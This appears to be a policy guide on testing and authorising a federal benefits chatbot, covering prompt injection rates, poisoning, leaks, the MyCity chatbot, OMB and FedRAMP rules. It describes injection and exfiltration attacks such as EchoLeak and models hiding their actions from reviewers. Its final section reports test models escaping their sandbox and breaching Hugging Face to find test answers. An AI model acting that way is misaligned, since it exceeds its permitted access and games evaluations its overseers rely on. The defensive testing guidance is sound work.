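Anthropic's coding test more closely simulated a persistent attacker. An automated tool made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, after practising on the same scenarios against earlier models. With extended reasoning on, Opus 5 failed in 0.56% of attempts, but those failures covered 13 of the 40 scenarios. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first figure without disclosing that repeated attempts had succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. Probes, which inspect incoming text for injected instructions, reduced the failures to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios.

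Results also vary with the task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted every attack in one coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

Newer models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection, though improvement is not automatic. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, though OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.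 Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. The researchers thought Anthropic had placed this finding beneath a reassuring headline.

An agency can't always get comparable figures on prompt injection. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for four kinds of use, OpenAI published a single score for connected services, and Google published none for Gemini 3.x. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses, partly because its newest models had already reached the top of commonly used tests. An agency should ask its provider for results on the exact model version, including the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. It can use these results to shortlist a model, but it still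 needs to test the assistant itself with the assistant's own prompt, documents and tools.

### Leaks from the retrieval store

A retrieval store can leak information without a clever attack, because the agency copies documents into it and the copies may not reflect later changes to the originals' permissions. If a manager restricts a staff manual but the index still has the old permissions, the assistant could quote the manual to someone who no longer has access. Deleted pages cause the same problem. Testers should restrict one document and delete another, then time how long the assistant continues to use each.

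Software that looks for exact strings won't catch every leak. A filter might block a Social Security number but allow "the claimant at that address told us she is hiding from her husband". The assistant can also leak information by refusing to answer. If it tells one claimant "I can't discuss the fraud investigation" and another "there is no investigation", the first claimant has learned that an investigation exists. Testers therefore need to compare replies across accounts as well as search for forbidden text.

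To measure leaks, the agency can put invented records in a test copy of the data store. Each record has a distinctive fact and a label showing who may see it. Testers sign in as someone without access and try to get the facts by asking for them directly or by requesting summaries and translations. If a fact appears in any form, they know which record leaked. They should check the assistant's logs and saved drafts as well as the screen, since a draft letter may contain text that a caseworker later removes.

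The agency should assume that a determined visitor will eventually extract the chatbot's system prompt. A simple, separate test is to give the whole prompt to an outsider and ask what harm they could do with it. If they could use it to sign in to a system, the prompt contains a password that should be stored elsewhere.

### Poisoned data

An attacker might poison a model by putting material on websites that a developer is likely to collect for training, so that the finished model behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase. The agency is unlikely to find this by asking the model questions, because it doesn't know the phrase. It has to rely mainly on the developer's account of the training data and on limiting what the model can do.

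Poisoning the retrieval store is easier, and the agency can do more about it. The planted text doesn't need to contain instructions. If a page gave the appeal deadline as 90 days instead of 30, a model following its instructions correctly would still give the wrong answer, with a link that makes it look official. An injection filter would not catch the false deadline because it reads like any ordinary statement.

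The agency can test its defences with a drill. A staff member changes one deadline in the test copy, without telling the content team, and checks whether the nightly comparison with the official website detects the change. The drill should also include a case in which the official page itself is wrong. The comparison will then find no difference, so only someone who knows the rules is likely to notice the error.

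The agency could also poison its own system by accident if it used visitors' ratings to improve the assistant automatically. A group of people could rate a wrong answer highly until the system favoured it. Staff should approve each change based on ratings, although this slows improvement.

### Wrong answers from New York City's chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot is the best-documented example of a public-sector assistant that gave wrong answers without anyone attacking it. The city launched it in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. StateScoop recounts that reporters at The Markup and THE CITY found that it told businesses they could break the law, for example by taking a cut of employees' tips. According to the Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong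 but left the chatbot online.

The city then improved some answers, apparently limited the questions the chatbot would answer, and told visitors not to treat its replies as legal or professional advice. The Markup (2026) reported that the city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, under a new mayor.

The chatbot was still unreliable in its last months. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025), published in December, describes a review in which the technology office found that the chatbot failed to respond to 23 of 48 questions it should have answered, including one about who the mayor was. When auditors asked about disposing of business rubbish, the chatbot refused to answer, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Changing the word order, or typing "nyc" instead of "NYC",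 could also change the result. The auditors warned that this might particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

The city and its auditors disagreed about how accurate the chatbot was. The technology office reported more than 95%. The auditors divided by the number of questions people had asked, instead of the number of prompts the office had recorded, and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Even at 92.7%, a million questions would produce 73,000 unsatisfactory responses. Both calculations relied on the office's own judgement of which answers were accurate, so neither was an independent test.

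People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but left only 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction among those who gave a rating, while the office counted negative feedback as about 2% of all chatbot responses. About 97% of questions received no rating, and a person who believes a false answer may give it a thumbs up, so an agency should not use ratings to calculate accuracy. It can use them to find examples for staff to review.

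The auditors recommended AI red-teaming, structured exercises in which testers try to make the system fail. The technology office disagreed, saying it already did this, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The auditors said the summary lacked the detail they needed to assess whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. In August 2026, a state audit found the same office had still not completed its procedures for monitoring AI accuracy, according to Smart Cities Dive.

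A stronger model would probably have avoided some of MyCity's mistakes, but it might not have fixed the refusals. Even a good model can be blocked from answering if the search misses the right page or a filter wrongly rejects the question. An agency therefore has to test the whole assistant and count unjustified refusals as failures. If those refusals don't count, a team can raise the accuracy score by making the assistant answer fewer questions.

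### Penetration tests and model red-teaming

An agency that adds CA-8 to its controls will commission a penetration test, and FedRAMP already requires one of the provider's service. Neither test necessarily includes a thorough attack on the model's behaviour, which requires different skills from penetration testing and produces different kinds of results.

| | Penetration test | Model red-team exercise |
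|---|---|---|
| Target | Servers, accounts, network connections and application code | The finished assistant's behaviour, with its prompt, documents and tools |
| Method | Security experts look for a way in and show how far it takes them | Testers write hostile messages and documents, study the replies and adapt |
| Typical finding | A flaw that the testers can reproduce whenever they like | A harmful result that may appear once in 50 attempts |
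| Typical repair | A patch or a changed setting | A narrower permission, a redesigned feature, a new filter or another model |
| Pass mark | No serious flaw left open, by a date the agency sets | A failure limit for each kind of harm, which the agency has to choose |

CA-8 requires testing but sets no pass mark, and the Moderate baseline sets no numerical limit on model failures. The agency should agree on its limits before testing starts. Otherwise, a team under pressure to launch can decide afterward that whatever failure rate it got is acceptable.

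Some attacks exploit both the model and the software around it. In EchoLeak, the model produced the image's address, the browser fetched the image, and a trusted web service forwarded the request. A penetration tester who ignored the model might have missed the attack, as might a red-teamer who read only the text of the answers. It is therefore better for one team to do both kinds of testing, or at least for the two teams to share their findings.

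Testers should know how the defences work. Nasr and colleagues recommend this because a test that hides the design only measures whether the attacker can guess it, and an outsider with enough time eventually might. They also warn that automated graders make mistakes and that attackers can fool them, so people should check a sample of the results, including some the grader marked as safe.

### What 300 clean trials prove

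Suppose staff choose 300 questions at random from the pilot's logs and the assistant answers all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

A clean result would therefore be unlikely at any failure rate above about 1%, but still plausible at 1%. Statisticians call this an upper limit of 1% with 95% confidence. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the limit. In a million conversations, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures.

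The agency would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1%, which would still allow up to 1,000 failures in a million conversations. One failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. The staff would then have to fix the cause and draw a new sample. Correcting only that answer would not be enough, because the failure is also evidence of how often the chatbot would fail on questions they hadn't asked.

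The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Questions from a pilot with 50 volunteers may be easier than those from the public, and testers who asked one question 300 times would learn little about how the chatbot answers others. The calculation also assumes that the graders notice every mistake.

The calculation doesn't give the same assurance about attacks, because attackers don't choose their messages at random. Suppose one message in 10,000 makes the assistant leak a file. A random sample of 300 messages would miss the leak 97% of the time. But an attacker can search until they find a message that works, then reuse it and share it with others, so the failure rate for that attacker could be close to 100%. The agency should use random samples to estimate how often ordinary visitors get wrong answers. To look for attacks, it should use skilled testers and give them time to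 adapt their methods.

### A test plan for the benefits assistant

The agency should test a separate copy of the assistant that has the same model version, system prompt, filters and tools as the live one but uses invented claimants. Version 1 needs the accuracy and content tests and a smaller injection exercise. Version 2 needs all the tests. The limits below are illustrative because no federal rule sets them.

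| Test | What the testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday accuracy | Grade answers to 300 questions drawn at random from the pilot | No error that could cost someone a benefit, and overall accuracy at least as good as the phone line's |
| High-stakes accuracy | Ask 100 chosen questions on deadlines, appeals and repayments | Every answer correct, or a referral to a person |
| Consistency | Ask 50 questions ten times each, with misspellings, different wording and other languages the agency serves | No contradictory answers about rights, amounts or dates |
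| Record access | Request each type of case as each type of user, directly through the lookup tool | Every result matches the access policy |
| Prompt injection | Spend two weeks on 20 scenarios, with at least 50 attempts at each | No private data reaches the wrong person, and no record changes without permission |
| Leaks | Search for 50 planted facts from accounts without access, and for deleted documents | No planted fact appears, and deleted documents disappear within a day |
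| Poisoned content | Change a deadline in the test copy's retrieval store | Staff receive an alert by the next morning |

For the accuracy tests, experienced caseworkers should write the correct answers, with the rule that supports each one, before they see the assistant's replies, because its confident wording might influence them. Two people then separately grade each reply as correct, incomplete, wrong, or wrong in a way that could cost someone money. They also mark whether each refusal was justified. If grading a reply takes five minutes, 300 replies will take the two graders 50 hours in total. A sample of 3,000 would take 500 hours, so few agencies are likely to test by hand for a failure rate of 0.1%.

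The comparison with the phone line matters because agency staff make mistakes too. Without it, officials may reject an assistant that is better than the current service, or accept a worse one because 93% sounds high. The agency should ask the assistant and the phone staff the same questions, ideally through callers whom the staff don't recognise as testers.

The injection scenarios should reflect the assistant's own design. One could involve a claimant who says they are a supervisor, another a medical letter with hidden text, and a third a page in the retrieval store containing a request for personal details. The report should give the share of attempts that succeeded, the number of scenarios with at least one success, and the worst result in each. The assistant fails the test if even one attempt in 1,000 sends a bank account number to a stranger. The agency can allow more successes when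 the result is only embarrassing, such as a rude poem.

The plan also needs a rule for retesting after a failure. The testers should keep some scenarios secret from the developers and write new variations for the second round. The team that fixes the problem will be tempted to add the successful attack to a block list and rerun the same test, which the assistant would then pass by recognising one sentence.

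### Limiting the harm when the model is fooled

The agency has to assume that some attack will eventually succeed, because no test can rule that out. Anthropic notes that prompt injections are especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act on a user's behalf. Removing either ability from a session limits what an attacker can gain, whatever the model does. The measures below all have drawbacks, and the agency should decide on most of these measures before it builds the assistant, because they affect the design.

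| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup tool reads a few fields of one case | A fooled model can't fetch other people's files | Caseworkers can't ask questions that span several cases |
| The system prompt contains no passwords or secret rules | Someone who extracts the prompt gains little | Developers must build the secret checks into ordinary software |
| A person confirms each message or change to a record | A fooled model can't act alone | Work takes longer, and people start approving by habit |
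| Ordinary software inserts amounts and dates | The model can't misquote a figure from the case file | Developers must write and maintain templates, and answers sound stiffer |
| Outside documents stay out of sessions with private data | Planted text can't direct the model to a case file | The assistant can't compare a claimant's letter with their record |
| Answers contain no images and only approved links | An attacker loses a common way to get data out | The assistant may be unable to link to a useful charity or state office |

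Separating outside documents from private data would have stopped EchoLeak early. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches apparently added options to exclude outside communications from some of Copilot's work, and they acknowledge that the assistant may then ignore relevant information. For version 2, the agency could have the model summarise a claimant's letter in a session without access to the case database, and the caseworker could copy anything useful into the session that has access. The copied text could still contain an instruction, so the caseworker should copy facts and not whole paragraphs. This is safer but tedious, and busy staff may look for ways around it.

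A confirmation screen that shows the model's own description of an action could hide an attack from the person reviewing it. In the study by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers usually had to make the model hide what it had done, and they succeeded thousands of times. The application should build the screen from the actual request, for example "Send letter to 14 Elm Street, including bank details", and highlight anything unusual, such as an address that isn't in the claimant's file.

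Checking 80 letters a day at a minute each also takes a caseworker an hour and twenty minutes. If the agency doesn't allow for that time, the caseworker will probably click through each letter in a few seconds. It may be better to require confirmation only for actions that are hard to reverse, and to let the assistant save drafts without it.

These measures are much less effective against wrong answers. Templates can help prevent errors in a payment amount, but the model can still misexplain the rule behind it, and the claimant would see no private file or suspicious link to suggest a problem. For questions about deadlines and appeals, the agency could have the assistant quote the official paragraph word for word, followed by the assistant's explanation, and show a phone number beside the quote. Visitors would have more to read, and the agency would need enough staff to answer the calls.

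## The agency's decision to open the chatbot to the public

Once testing ends, the authorising official decides whether the security results are good enough. If the chatbot could seriously affect people's rights or benefits, an OMB policy separate from FedRAMP also requires an official to accept the risks of using AI. The agency has other duties under privacy, records and disability law.

### From the certification package to a signed letter

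Suppose the agency has chosen a Class C model service for version 2 of the benefits assistant. The official's staff first read the certification package. Under FedRAMP's agency rules, which took effect on 4 July 2026, they must review the provider's secure configuration guide and set the relevant security settings. They should also consider the third-party resources behind the service. If the package conflicts with the agency's findings, for example because a test found a readable copy of a log that the provider describes as encrypted, the agency must work with FedRAMP to resolve the conflict.

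The staff then put together the agency's own file, which contains a security plan, a report on how the agency's controls performed in testing, and a plan for fixing the remaining weaknesses. Version 2 handles personal information, so under OMB's Circular A-130 the agency's senior privacy official reviews the file before the authorising official decides.

A short list of remaining risks helps the official more than a long list of controls that passed. The short list for version 2 might look like this.

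| Remaining risk | What reduces it | Official's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a claimant's letter steer the model | The application keeps letters out of sessions that can reach the case database | Accept |
| The host's staff read a conversation that a filter flagged | The agency has applied to switch off human review | Accept once the account settings show the change |
| Someone planted a weakness in the model during training | The lookup tool can read only a few fields | Accept, and record that no test covers it |
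| A deleted staff manual stays in the search index for three days | Staff can rebuild the index by hand | Refuse until deletion takes a day or less |

The item in the last row would delay the launch of version 2, but the official could still authorise version 1, whose index contains only public pages. An official can also limit an authorisation to a set period or group of users. After the official signs, the agency must file the ATO letter with FedRAMP through an online form. If it doesn't, the Marketplace's count of authorisations will be too low, and other buyers may rely on that count.

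### How far the agency may rely on the certification

Because the law presumes that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, the official does not have to have the host's data centre inspected again. The presumption does not cover the agency's part of a shared control or the decision to put claimants' files into the service. The same section of the U.S. Code lets the agency head find a demonstrable need for further security requirements.

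Shortly before the rules took effect, FedRAMP reworded its limit on what agencies can require of a certified service. The May preview barred agencies from placing additional "security requirements" on the service. The final rule keeps that heading, but its text bars them from requiring additional "information or materials". The new wording matters for chatbots because a host's prompt injection results and its account of the training data are information that certification packages don't have to contain.

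An agency that requests such material must notify FedRAMP, even if the provider supplies it willingly. To require it, the agency needs the finding of demonstrable need. That finding should not be hard to write for version 2, because the assistant will handle private files and neither type of certification requires anyone to test how the model responds to planted instructions. An agency that wants to insist on Rev5 over 20x because it distrusts automated checks needs the same kind of finding, which would be harder to justify.

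### When an AI use is high-impact

OMB director Russell Vought's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets policy on agencies' own use of AI. It defines a use as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. The definition also covers effects on people's privacy and access to critical government services. A use can qualify even if a person makes the final decision.

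The memorandum replaced a Biden administration policy, M-24-10, which had separate categories for effects on rights and on safety. The new memorandum kept the idea of minimum practices for risky uses. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both policies to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

Vought listed purposes for which agencies must presume an AI use is high-impact. One entry covers people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits, decisions on whether they remain eligible, and fraud detection. The presumption applies only where the AI is a principal basis for an *agency* decision or action.

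Version 1 probably falls below this line, because the agency hasn't made a decision when a visitor reads a wrong deadline and gives up on a claim. Someone could argue the opposite, since the general definition isn't restricted to agency decisions and a person who never applies has lost access to a benefit. That argument is weak while visitors can check the official page or call an office, but it would become strong if the agency closed its phone line and made the assistant the main source of advice.

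Version 2 is harder to classify. It only tells claimants what caseworkers have already decided, and Vought noted that AI can be part of a benefits process without being a principal basis for the outcome. But caseworkers will also use version 2. If a caseworker asks it to summarize a 60-page file and ends someone's payments after reading only the summary, the model's output was the principal basis for that decision, even if a person signed the letter.

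The agency should therefore treat version 2 as high-impact. If it disagrees, and the use falls within the listed purposes, an official must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse it at any time. The agency must also publish a summary. Another agency could reach the opposite conclusion about the same product. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns of fragmented governance across the government, with uneven protection for the people AI affects most.

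The September 2026 order that renamed AI "super intelligence" did not change this test. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt from the name change. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to draft a new definition for Congress. Even a new definition might not affect the memorandum directly, because the order relies on a definition in title 15 of the U.S. Code, while Vought used one from the defence authorisation act for 2019.

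### The minimum practices for version 2

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven practices for their high-impact uses. An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

| Practice | What it would mean for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Test the finished assistant by questioning it, since the agency cannot inspect the model, and plan how to reduce the risks found |
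| Impact assessment | Compare the assistant with the present service, describe its data and its effects on privacy and civil rights, and set dates for reassessment |
| Ongoing monitoring | Have people regularly review samples of conversations and look for harmful effects |
| Training | Teach caseworkers where the assistant tends to go wrong |
| Human oversight | Leave eligibility decisions to caseworkers, and send people to the phone line when a lookup fails |
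| Human review and appeal | Let a claimant challenge a decision that relied on the assistant |
| Public feedback | Give claimants a way to report problems, and use the reports |

An agency employee who did not work on the chatbot must review the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. Vought encouraged agencies to choose an official responsible for the programme's results, so for version 2 this might be the head of benefits instead of the head of IT security.

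The seven practices are broad, and an agency could carry them all out poorly. Vought set no accuracy threshold for the tests. The appeal practice may also fail to cover the most likely injury. It applies to people affected by "AI-enabled decisions", but a claimant who files late because the assistant gave the wrong date has been harmed by bad advice rather than a decision. An ordinary appeal might treat the late filing as the claimant's own fault. The agency could fix this by adopting a rule to accept a late claim if the conversation log shows the assistant's error. Without such a rule, the claimant has little to rely on, because the memorandum creates no rights for the public.

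An agency can be excused from the practices in two ways. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it and, where possible, people can choose whether to take part. The agency must still follow the practices during the pilot where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. That officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid. A missed launch date would not seem to qualify as an unacceptable impediment.

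### Contract terms

Vought also recommended that contracts stop vendors from using government data to train or improve their commercial products without the agency's express permission. A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, which the White House (2025) announced the same day, requires a similar ban. Vendors can't use the non-public data that agencies put into a system, or the results that come out, to train publicly or commercially available AI. Neither memorandum covers a model that only governments use, and neither does OpenAI's promise to the military, so the benefits agency should ban training on claimants' conversations for any purpose it hasn't approved.

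OMB's later memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers the content of language models' answers. One principle, as quoted by GovExec (2025), is that models "shall prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to start writing the principles into contracts for language models and to give staff a way to report answers that break them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

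Vendors must support this with documents. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, these include model and system cards, which describe a model's training and safeguards, and its scores on tests of accuracy and bias. FedRAMP's rule on additional information has no exception for documents that OMB wants agencies to collect, so a cautious agency would notify FedRAMP when it asks a certified provider for them.

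*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued its own clause for language models as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so it would reach many agencies that buy chatbots through GSA.

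Under the clause, the contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. This requirement is weaker than the OMB principle, which has no such qualification, but a vendor is more likely to agree to it. The government may run automated assessments of the model for truthfulness, bias and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had satisfactorily dealt with the problem. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that a user accepts by clicking a button. A contractor that materially violates the clause must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours.

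The final clause covers "Government Usage Context", meaning records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. This could include some of the metadata that FedRAMP's definition of federal customer data leaves out, such as a provider's record that questions about one benefit had tripled. Labels that reveal something about a claimant may still need a separate contract term.

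The June draft banned the use of government data for model training, according to PubKGroup, a government contracting news service. GSA made many changes after that draft, so a buyer should check that the final wording still includes the ban before leaving a separate training term out of the contract.

### Privacy, records and accessibility

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it introduces technology that collects identifiable information from the public. The assessment explains what the agency collects and why, who will see it and how the agency will protect it. Version 2 clearly needs one, and the agency should also write one for version 1 because visitors may type identifiable information into the chatbot.

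The Privacy Act also requires an agency to publish a notice for any set of records it looks up by a person's name or identifying number. This rule would apply to the version 2 logs if staff searched them by claimant. The agency might be able to cover the logs by amending the notice for its existing case files. Logs that staff can search only by date would probably not need a notice.

To protect visitors' privacy, the agency wants to delete version 1's conversations quickly, but federal records law allows it to destroy records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives. It has to find or obtain a schedule that fits chatbot logs before it sets them to delete automatically. The same requirement applies to conversation histories in the provider's service, where a default setting might erase records the agency has to keep or retain records it promised to delete.

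Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal technology to be accessible to people with disabilities. A chat window, for example, must work without a mouse and let screen-reading software announce each new reply. Even if the window meets these requirements, the chatbot's answers may still serve people with disabilities poorly, a risk that New York City's auditors raised about MyCity. The agency should therefore invite people with disabilities to test both the window and the answers.

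An agency may need approval even for a feedback form, and Vought encouraged agencies to ask OMB whether the Paperwork Reduction Act applies when they collect comments from the public.

### What the public can find out

Most agencies must list their AI uses at least once a year and publish the list, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. These inventories are the obvious place to look for public chatbots. An early entry from the Department of Education described Aidan, an assistant that answers questions about student aid on StudentAid.gov. It reported that in just over two years Aidan had served more than 2.6 million people, who sent over 11 million messages.

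Those figures show that many people will use a federal chatbot, but the description gave no error rate. M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish their test results, impact assessments or ATO letters, although OMB can ask for more in its instructions for the inventories. A visitor to the benefits assistant could therefore find it in the inventory but not learn how often it gives wrong answers. The agency could publish its accuracy results and the date of the last test on the page where people use the assistant.

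### Who checks whether the answers are right

Suppose version 1 gives a wrong deadline by mistake, without any tampering. The authorising official's list of remaining risks might omit this one, because NIST's definition of a loss of integrity does not cover a model's own mistakes. The official might reasonably assume that the AI reviewers deal with them.

The AI reviewers, however, decided that version 1 was not high-impact, so none of the minimum practices, including pre-deployment testing, applies to it. The reviewers might reasonably assume that a chatbot with an ATO, running on a certified model, has already passed a test of its answers. The contracting officer has the developer's accuracy scores on file, but the developer measured them without the agency's prompt and documents. GSA's clause allows the government to assess the model but does not require it to. As a result, nobody has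 tested the chatbot by asking it about the deadline, even though everyone has followed the rules.

The gap is smaller in Version 2 because a high-impact use must be tested before deployment, but prompt injection is split between the two reviews. Vought included deliberate manipulation of an AI among the risks to manage when it affects the outcome of a decision, but left out the security and confidentiality of the data people put into the model. The AI review would therefore cover a planted sentence that distorts a caseworker's summary, while the security review would cover the same sentence if it sent a bank account number to a stranger. The two groups could each commission only half of the test, which one team should do in full.

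### One review or two

A single review would put every risk before one official, who could not assume that someone else had checked the assistant's accuracy. The official who signs for security ought to know if the assistant is often wrong. A single review would also save work, because both reviews need a description of the system, its data and its tests. Vought told agencies to avoid redundant work and to adapt their security authorisation processes to AI.

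But the reviews examine different things. An ATO covers the whole information system, including servers and accounts, while M-25-21 applies only to the functions that rely on AI. One system can also have several uses, and an agency might safely let the same assistant explain a form but not summarise a file for an eligibility decision. The reviews also need different expertise, because a security specialist may not notice that an answer misstates a rule on part-time earnings, nor a benefits expert an open network port. If both reviews went into one file with hundreds of security controls, accuracy could easily get only a cursory check.

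Current policy settles part of the question, because Vought kept the acceptance of AI risk separate from the authorisation of information systems. This separation is probably right for version 2, where the head of benefits should be able to refuse a launch that the security official would allow. The two officials can still use the same evidence. The agency could put a named person in charge of accuracy, attach that person's signed test results to both files, and make those results a condition of the ATO.

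No federal rule requires anyone to sign off on the accuracy of version 1, but M-25-21 directs each agency to write a policy that sets acceptable uses of generative AI and safeguards for them. The benefits agency could use that policy to require an accuracy test for every chatbot it opens to the public, whether or not the chatbot is high-impact.

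## Keeping the approval when models change or incidents occur

The test results behind an ATO cover one model with one system prompt and one set of documents. After launch, the model host will keep patching its servers, adjusting its filters and adding newer models, usually without needing the agency's consent. FedRAMP's rules determine which of these changes the agency hears about and how soon.

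### How FedRAMP sorts changes

Providers used to need the government's permission to make a significant change to a certified service. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that providers could adopt a new process and give notice instead. FedRAMP said the old requirement had been one of the main incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their products. It also wanted agencies to get new capabilities "without undue delay".

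FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the process for services in Classes B, C and D. A change is significant if it is likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. The provider classifies each significant change as one of four types.

| Type of change | What it covers | Example for a model host | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular maintenance | Patching the inference servers or adding capacity | None |
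| Adaptive | Occasional changes that need planning but no in-depth security assessment | Adding a model to an approved AI service, with no federal customer data going to a new service | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Rare changes that alter the service's risks and need in-depth assessment | Adding an AI capability that uses federal customer data in a new way, such as training on it | At least 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 after finishing and 5 after verification |
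| Class change | Changes likely to move the whole service to another class | Moving from Class B to Class C | The provider needs a new assessment, outside these rules |

Each notice of an adaptive or transformative change must explain why the provider chose that type, summarise the effect on customers and include the provider's impact analysis, so agencies can examine the provider's reasoning. Agencies receive no notice when the provider classifies a change as routine. The provider has to show its records of that classification only to FedRAMP, on request.

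In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change before sending the paperwork. A host could use this exception to withdraw a model that had started leaking data. FedRAMP can require advance approval of changes only as a condition of a corrective action plan or another agreement.

The new process has been optional since 4 July 2026 and becomes mandatory for existing certified services on 1 January 2027. Rev5 services then have a grace period until 1 June 2027, and 20x services have one until their first independent assessment that starts after 1 January. An agency should ask which process its host currently follows.

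### Both timelines for the benefits assistant

Suppose version 2 of the benefits assistant runs on a Class C model service, and the host finishes adding a newer model on Monday 1 March 2027. No new company or service receives claimants' text, so the change is adaptive, and the host has until Monday 15 March to tell the agency. If the agency's application is set to use the newest model, claimants could use a model for two weeks that nobody at the agency has tested. The agency can avoid this by setting the application to use an exact version, which keeps claimants on the current model until the agency decides to switch.

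Suppose the host plans a memory feature that stores facts from earlier conversations in another company's database. This change is transformative because it sends federal customer data to a new service and uses that data in a new way. If the host starts work on 12 April, finishes on 16 April and completes its verification on 30 April, these are its deadlines.

| Deadline in 2027 | What the host must send or publish |
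|---|---|
| 1 March | Initial plans, with the likely effects on security |
| 29 March | Final plans |
| 23 April | Confirmation that the change is finished |
| 7 May | The results of verification, any new risks, and the security assessment report if there is one |
| 28 May | Updated user guides and other service documents |

Six weeks should give the agency time to read the plans and find out how to keep the feature switched off, but it may not be enough to test it, because the host has to share its plans and does not have to give early access. FedRAMP recommends an outside assessor's review beforehand only where a security decision needs human judgement.

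FedRAMP's two AI examples classify changes by what happens to the data, not by how the model behaves, so switching to a much more capable model, or one that attackers can fool more easily, could count as adaptive. But FedRAMP defines a transformative change as one that introduces substantive potential risks likely to affect "existing risk determinations". The official who authorised version 2 accepted the risk of hidden instructions partly because of tests on the old model. If the new model failed those tests twice as often, that would affect the official's decision. The host doesn't know the agency's test results, though, so it would probably follow the example and call the change adaptive.

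Smaller changes may not trigger a notice. FedRAMP's examples of routine changes include tuning performance settings and deploying normal fixes and improvements from a regular development cycle. A host could reasonably put a weekly adjustment to its safety filter in that category. Most software customers would not want a notice about every such fix, but a slightly stricter filter could make the benefits assistant refuse questions about domestic violence that it answered the week before.

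### GPT-5.6 and the attack on Hugging Face

A model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT Enterprise in July 2026 illustrates a gap in these rules. When OpenAI announced the service's Moderate certification in April, it offered agencies GPT-5.5. It released the GPT-5.6 family to the public on 9 July, and federal customers could use the new models the next day, according to a company spokesperson cited in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. The Department of Health and Human Services received them in late July.

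OpenAI was meanwhile testing how well several models could break into computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. It had not given them direct internet access, but they found a way online. From 10 July they used exposed passwords and software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

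OpenAI (2026) first attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described a smaller role for Sol. The unreleased model drove the main intrusion, while agents running on Sol reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, before the attack, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

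Nextgov/FCW reports that the models reached government weeks after the attack, which roughly fits the health department's date. But by the spokesperson's account, federal customers had GPT-5.6 before either company had disclosed anything.

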